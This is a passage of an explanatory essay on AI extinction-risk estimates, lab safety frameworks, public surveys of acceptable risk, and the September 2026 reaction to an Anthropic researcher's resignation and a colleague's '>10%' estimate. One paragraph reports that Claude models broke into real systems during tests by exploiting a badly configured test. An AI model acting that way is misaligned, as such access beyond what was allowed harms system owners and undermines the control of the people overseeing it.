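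AI companies describe their limits in safety frameworks. As of December 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not state an acceptable probability of extinction. They relied mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7% on setting a risk tolerance because its framework only implied one. The paper recommended that the developer state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

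Musk's xAI published numerical acceptance criteria in 2025. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on one test. These are limits on test results, and it is unclear what chance of disaster they imply.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI safety frameworks fail to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" Capability thresholds alone do leave it unanswered, because outsiders can't tell from them whether a company is accepting a risk of one in a thousand or one in a billion. But they are practical, because developers can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, and can't yet measure how much this raises the chance of a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to choose the capabilities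 at which it must add safeguards or stop. The company would have to defend both the limit and the estimated link between capability and risk.

### What the public would accept

Few surveys have asked people how much risk from AI they would accept. The most direct is an Australian one, described by Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. It had 933 respondents, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates its technical report to November 2025. In Noetel's paraphrase of the questions:

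- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

The second result is relevant to the argument between Häggström and Bostrom. For someone with 40 years left, Bostrom's simplest formula would allow a 33% chance of immediate death in exchange for 20 extra years. Half of the respondents refused a risk about a thirtieth as large, even though the offer also included a solution to climate change. That supports Häggström's guess that people don't try to maximise their life expectancy. But he expected people to reject even a 1% risk, and it seems that many of the other half would accept it. Some respondents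 may also have taken "catastrophic" to mean something less than extinction.

The support for a delay is harder to interpret. If successful AI would let people live for 1,400 years, the best choice under Bostrom's waiting formula is to launch at once, even if ten years of work would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. The public preferred to wait, but Noetel doesn't mention telling respondents how many people might die during the delay who could have been saved by AI. Including those deaths in the question might have changed the answer.

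The answers are also hard to reconcile. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million. If 94% want that level of safety and half would accept a 1% catastrophic risk for large benefits, at least 44% gave both answers. Some may have thought the benefits justified an exception, and others may not have realized how far apart the two risks are. In a comment on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about a survey, one of the researchers doubted that most people, himself included, could judge probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The huge change in the public's answers in the "1 in X" experiment supports his view.

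Noetel's gap of "at least 4,000 times" is much smaller than Russell's, apparently because Noetel compares expected deaths. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and he likens the risk from AI to five airliners crashing every day. Russell compares annual probabilities, regardless of the number of deaths.

American pollsters have mostly asked about policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 US adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025 want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The institute's full analysis adds that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until then. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, which is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording. But a September 2026 poll for Politico also found more support for a pause than for carrying on, by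 48% to 31%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

"Proven safe" has no number attached, so the 64% doesn't reveal how much risk those respondents would accept.

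## What happens when such odds are stated in public

Tegmark wants AI companies to publish the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence, along with the calculation behind it. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic employee gave a chance of human extinction in a short post on X, without a calculation. Within days, people who had never heard of p(doom) were arguing about it.

### The posts of 8 September 2026

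That evening Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately".

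The rest of the seven-post thread was mostly about why people carry on regardless. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work real but too weak for the pressure they were under. He thought researchers who saw the hazards kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The blogger paddo (2026) quotes two of his conclusions in *I Agree With Jacob*, that nobody should launch the last stage of the race "from a private company's Slack" and that avoiding disaster might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

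Coxon gave no odds, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did so in a reply. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve it.

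Coxon gave a time span of about four years, and Hubinger gave one of ten. Combining Coxon's date with Hubinger's number produces a more alarming forecast than either man made, which may be how Shendruk arrived at "by 2030". The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried that people would drop the word "could" and repeat the date as a prediction. He noted that someone may expect dangerous capabilities by 2030 without expecting companies to deploy them, safeguards to fail and everyone to die by then.

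The first local reports also changed the number. Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* left out "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's post. It did include the useful qualification that Hubinger considered the current risks low.

### Replies from the labs

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and that concern generally rose with seniority. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. The question is fair because Marks's phrase, unlike Hubinger's, allows for outcomes that people would survive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this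 AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution", and two of the company's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that week. Axios quoted him as expecting that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, they would permanently lose control of it, and "most people could die" as a result. He did not give a probability, though he had given several in earlier years.

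The companies said much less than their employees. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, paddo reports. On 13 September, the day after he published his essay on pacing AI development, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Coxon agreed about the danger, but Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, and Amodei's essay ruled out a halt to training.

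### Coxon's length of service

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". But the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", suggesting that he had spent all that time at Anthropic.

Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested. Other accounts make his stay shorter. According to a report cited by paddo, he joined in July, which would allow ten weeks at most. In a post reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer told Coxon he was surprised at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Four months is the best-supported figure, because it comes from Coxon himself and fits Anthropic's six-month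 vesting requirement. He had therefore spent more than two and a half of the three years at OpenAI.

He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". In his thread, he made the harsher charge that neither company was acting responsibly.

His short stay matters less to his claim about what insiders believe, because Hubinger and Marks, who lead teams at Anthropic, confirmed that claim under their own names. But they were reporting what people who build AI believe, so their agreement is good evidence that the fear is sincere and much weaker evidence that it is justified.

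### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. Some reports counted views as people, but one person can view a post several times. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

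Most people who saw the first post may never have seen the claim about extinction, which was in a separate post. On 10 September, the first post had over 150 million views and the one about extinction had 24 million, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Many people will have learned of the claim from the news instead.

paddo thinks the thread spread because senior people inside the labs confirmed it. It also helped that Anthropic had largely escaped such public rebukes before, as Fortune (2026) noted, while OpenAI had received most of them. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, points to the attack on Hugging Face that summer, which had given people a concrete example of the danger.

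Lichtenberg adds that the public had already turned against the industry for other reasons. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Two other pollsters found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start from a true or false claim, so the number of views is no evidence about the size of the risk.

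These explanations are compatible, and a single episode can't show how much each contributed. But the number alone can't have been enough, because Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for nearly two years and nothing like this had happened.

### Suspicion, doubt and complaint

Many people were alarmed. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend who reports on local arts asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Others were angry. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated Hubinger's post as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

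Sceptics suspected marketing. Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios found that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Some noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. The timing suggests that he had planned the publicity, as people with something to announce usually do, but not that he was insincere. He had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Marketing also seems an unlikely motive for Hubinger, who admitted that his employer has no plan for controlling its future products.

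Bremmer thought Coxon had too little experience to judge the odds, while Hubinger's job title made his guess seem authoritative. Gold wrote that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume that "10%" from an alignment science lead is an expert estimate. The engineer Bryan Cantrill, whom Gold cites, thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the atmosphere inside the labs.

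Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who said the recent cases "have generally been security incidents". Dinaburg admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, and he wouldn't predict the future. But if the immediate danger is AI agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch, he thought better security was a more attainable first step. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. Existing defences are designed for human attackers, who need sleep, and she thought 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

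Anthropic's own explanation of such incidents had shifted. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests, and described the break-ins mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, since the models exploited a badly configured test. Better security would help with the operational failures whatever the chance of extinction.

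Journalists also complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what they could do. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini wrote that he named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no new law. That criticism is partly unfair, because his thread mentioned a temporary ban. Her complaint about evidence is stronger, because Coxon gave no example of a company seeing a specific warning sign and ignoring it, so regulators had no decision to investigate.

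### What politicians did

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were compulsory safeguards and a thorough testing system, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found the response faster and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning of this kind.

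Bernie Sanders went furthest, saying on 9 September that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, because the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Axios reported that he also invited senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Coxon and Hubinger gave him a better argument for the bill, but paddo notes that he was already drafting it.

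The ban had not become law by early December, and the labs were still training and releasing new models. In early October the industry agreed to a voluntary safety pact with President Trump, Fortune reported. The administration had already preferred a voluntary approach before Coxon resigned, and its framework for reviewing models dated from August. The episode therefore changed what politicians would say much more clearly than what companies had to do.

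### Why 10% sounds different outside a lab

Among AI researchers, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios explained. Colleagues know that the speaker hasn't measured the risk. They have also heard 1% and 50% from people they respect, so 10% sounds moderate to them.

Most people have no such range of figures in mind, so they compare 10% with the risks of flying or taking a medicine, where odds anywhere near that high would be intolerable. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing just before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Passengers would assume the figure came from tests and would expect Boeing to stop building the aircraft.

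That second expectation explains much of the anger. Hubinger thinks the danger is grave and continues to work at Anthropic. Someone who believes rival labs would carry on anyway sees no contradiction in this, but most people had never heard that argument, so to them he seemed either not to mean what he said or not to care.

The public may misunderstand where the number comes from, but it is right about the size. A sincerely held subjective probability of 10% is still one chance in ten, even if it is called an expression of uncertainty. A person who believes it has as much reason to avoid the danger as if the figure had come from a test. Other people don't have to adopt Hubinger's figure, but posting a number without reasons makes it hard for them to decide whether they should.

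### Polls before and after

For years pollsters have asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. A year later, a survey with nearly the same wording found 36% overall, but 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025.

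Other polls asked about likelihood or risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey from October 2025. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes one from the following summer. After Coxon's resignation, Politico asked about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about threats to human survival.

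| Poll, as reported by | Date | Respondents | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
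| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Common Dreams | mid-September 2026 | Americans | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions in the last three rows differ too much to show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. "Likely to go extinct" is a much stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten human survival". Between the two polls about likelihood, the figure fell from 53% to 27% although people had no obvious reason to feel safer, which suggests that the wording and the choice of respondents matter a lot. These polls don't include the same question about extinction from both shortly before and shortly after the episode, so they can't show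 how far it changed opinion.

Headlines also exaggerated the results. The Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds of Politico's respondents saw a moderate risk, but Landymore's (2026) article about the same respondents was titled *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online forum page, pointed out that the question may measure how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Many people are evidently concerned about things they don't expect to happen soon. In an earlier YouGov poll about several possible causes of extinction, about 70% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, but only 18% thought the end of the human race, from any cause, was at least somewhat likely within a decade.

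Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question, and in September 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Even if the episode made people more afraid of extinction, it doesn't seem to have made them much more pessimistic about AI in general.

Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Cruz and Sanders both expressed alarm, but their voters may be moving apart on the issue. Some or all of the rise among liberals may have come before Coxon's post.

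Even after the episode, more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

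### Experiments on extinction messages

Unlike a poll, an experiment that randomly assigns people to see a warning can separate the warning's effect from that of everything else in the news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) to test the criticism by Bender and others that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as discrimination.

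In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

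This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. The Quinnipiac poll is further evidence against it. After three weeks of news about extinction, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. But the experiments had people read a few headlines, which is different from living through weeks of coverage. They also measured how people felt, whereas Ng's complaint was about regulators' time. A senator who spends an afternoon at a briefing on superintelligence can't spend it on privacy law, even if the senator is worried about both.

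These experiments also don't show what the odds add to a warning, because Hoes and Gilardi compared types of headline. To find out, researchers could give people the same warning with no number, with 1% and with 10%. They could also attribute the warning to an AI company's employee in one version and to an independent scientist in another. The speaker might matter a great deal. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people may doubt what these leaders say about benefits and still believe them about dangers, since a company normally has little reason to criticize its own product.

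The public's answers in the "1 in X" experiment suggest that the exact number may not matter much to listeners. If a new format and a few examples can change people's own estimates so much, many of them probably hear "more than 10%" simply as "a serious risk", which tells them that an insider is worried but not how much.

### Belief without action

Public warnings about AI seem to have made people numb. SmarterArticles describes people who read Hubinger's odds and asked a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. In the Yahoo News survey, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

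Using a chatbot is a poor test of that. One person who gives it up loses a useful tool and lowers the risk of extinction by almost nothing. Some researchers stay at the labs for the same reason, and the argument is stronger for a customer, who has far less influence.

The Argument's poll is better evidence. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI.

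Some of them may have been thinking of extinction in the distant future. In YouGov's earlier poll, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, nearly three times the share who thought so for the next ten. Someone who expects extinction in several centuries can sensibly care more about the rent. Others may have thought that no politician could do anything about it. A low ranking could therefore reflect numbness, a belief that extinction is far off, or a sense of helplessness.

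If repeated warnings numbed people, concern should fall as the warnings accumulate. Concern fell between 2023 and late 2024, a period with several prominent warnings, but rose again in 2025, so any numbness didn't last. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real to people. The poll was from early summer, before the attack on Hugging Face.

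### The reception of the 2023 statement

For comparison, the *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023 warned of extinction without giving any odds. It made headlines around the world, but public concern hardly changed. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and in November the figure was 43%.

Governments reacted more than the public did. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said within days that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In November, at a summit Sunak hosted, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. The statement was not the only cause, since politicians had been paying attention to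 AI from the time ChatGPT was released. But it shows that people can get governments to discuss extinction without stating odds.

It probably helped the statement that its signatories were eminent and that none of them had to defend a number. Critics such as Ng could ask how extinction would happen, but they had no percentage to attack. In 2026, much of the argument was about whether Hubinger had any basis for his percentage. But people could compare his figure with the risks of a plane or a reactor, which they couldn't do with the phrase "a global priority".

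In the United States, the first policy response in 2023 was also voluntary. Seven AI companies made safety commitments at the White House that July. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By October 2026, the industry was again signing a voluntary pact.
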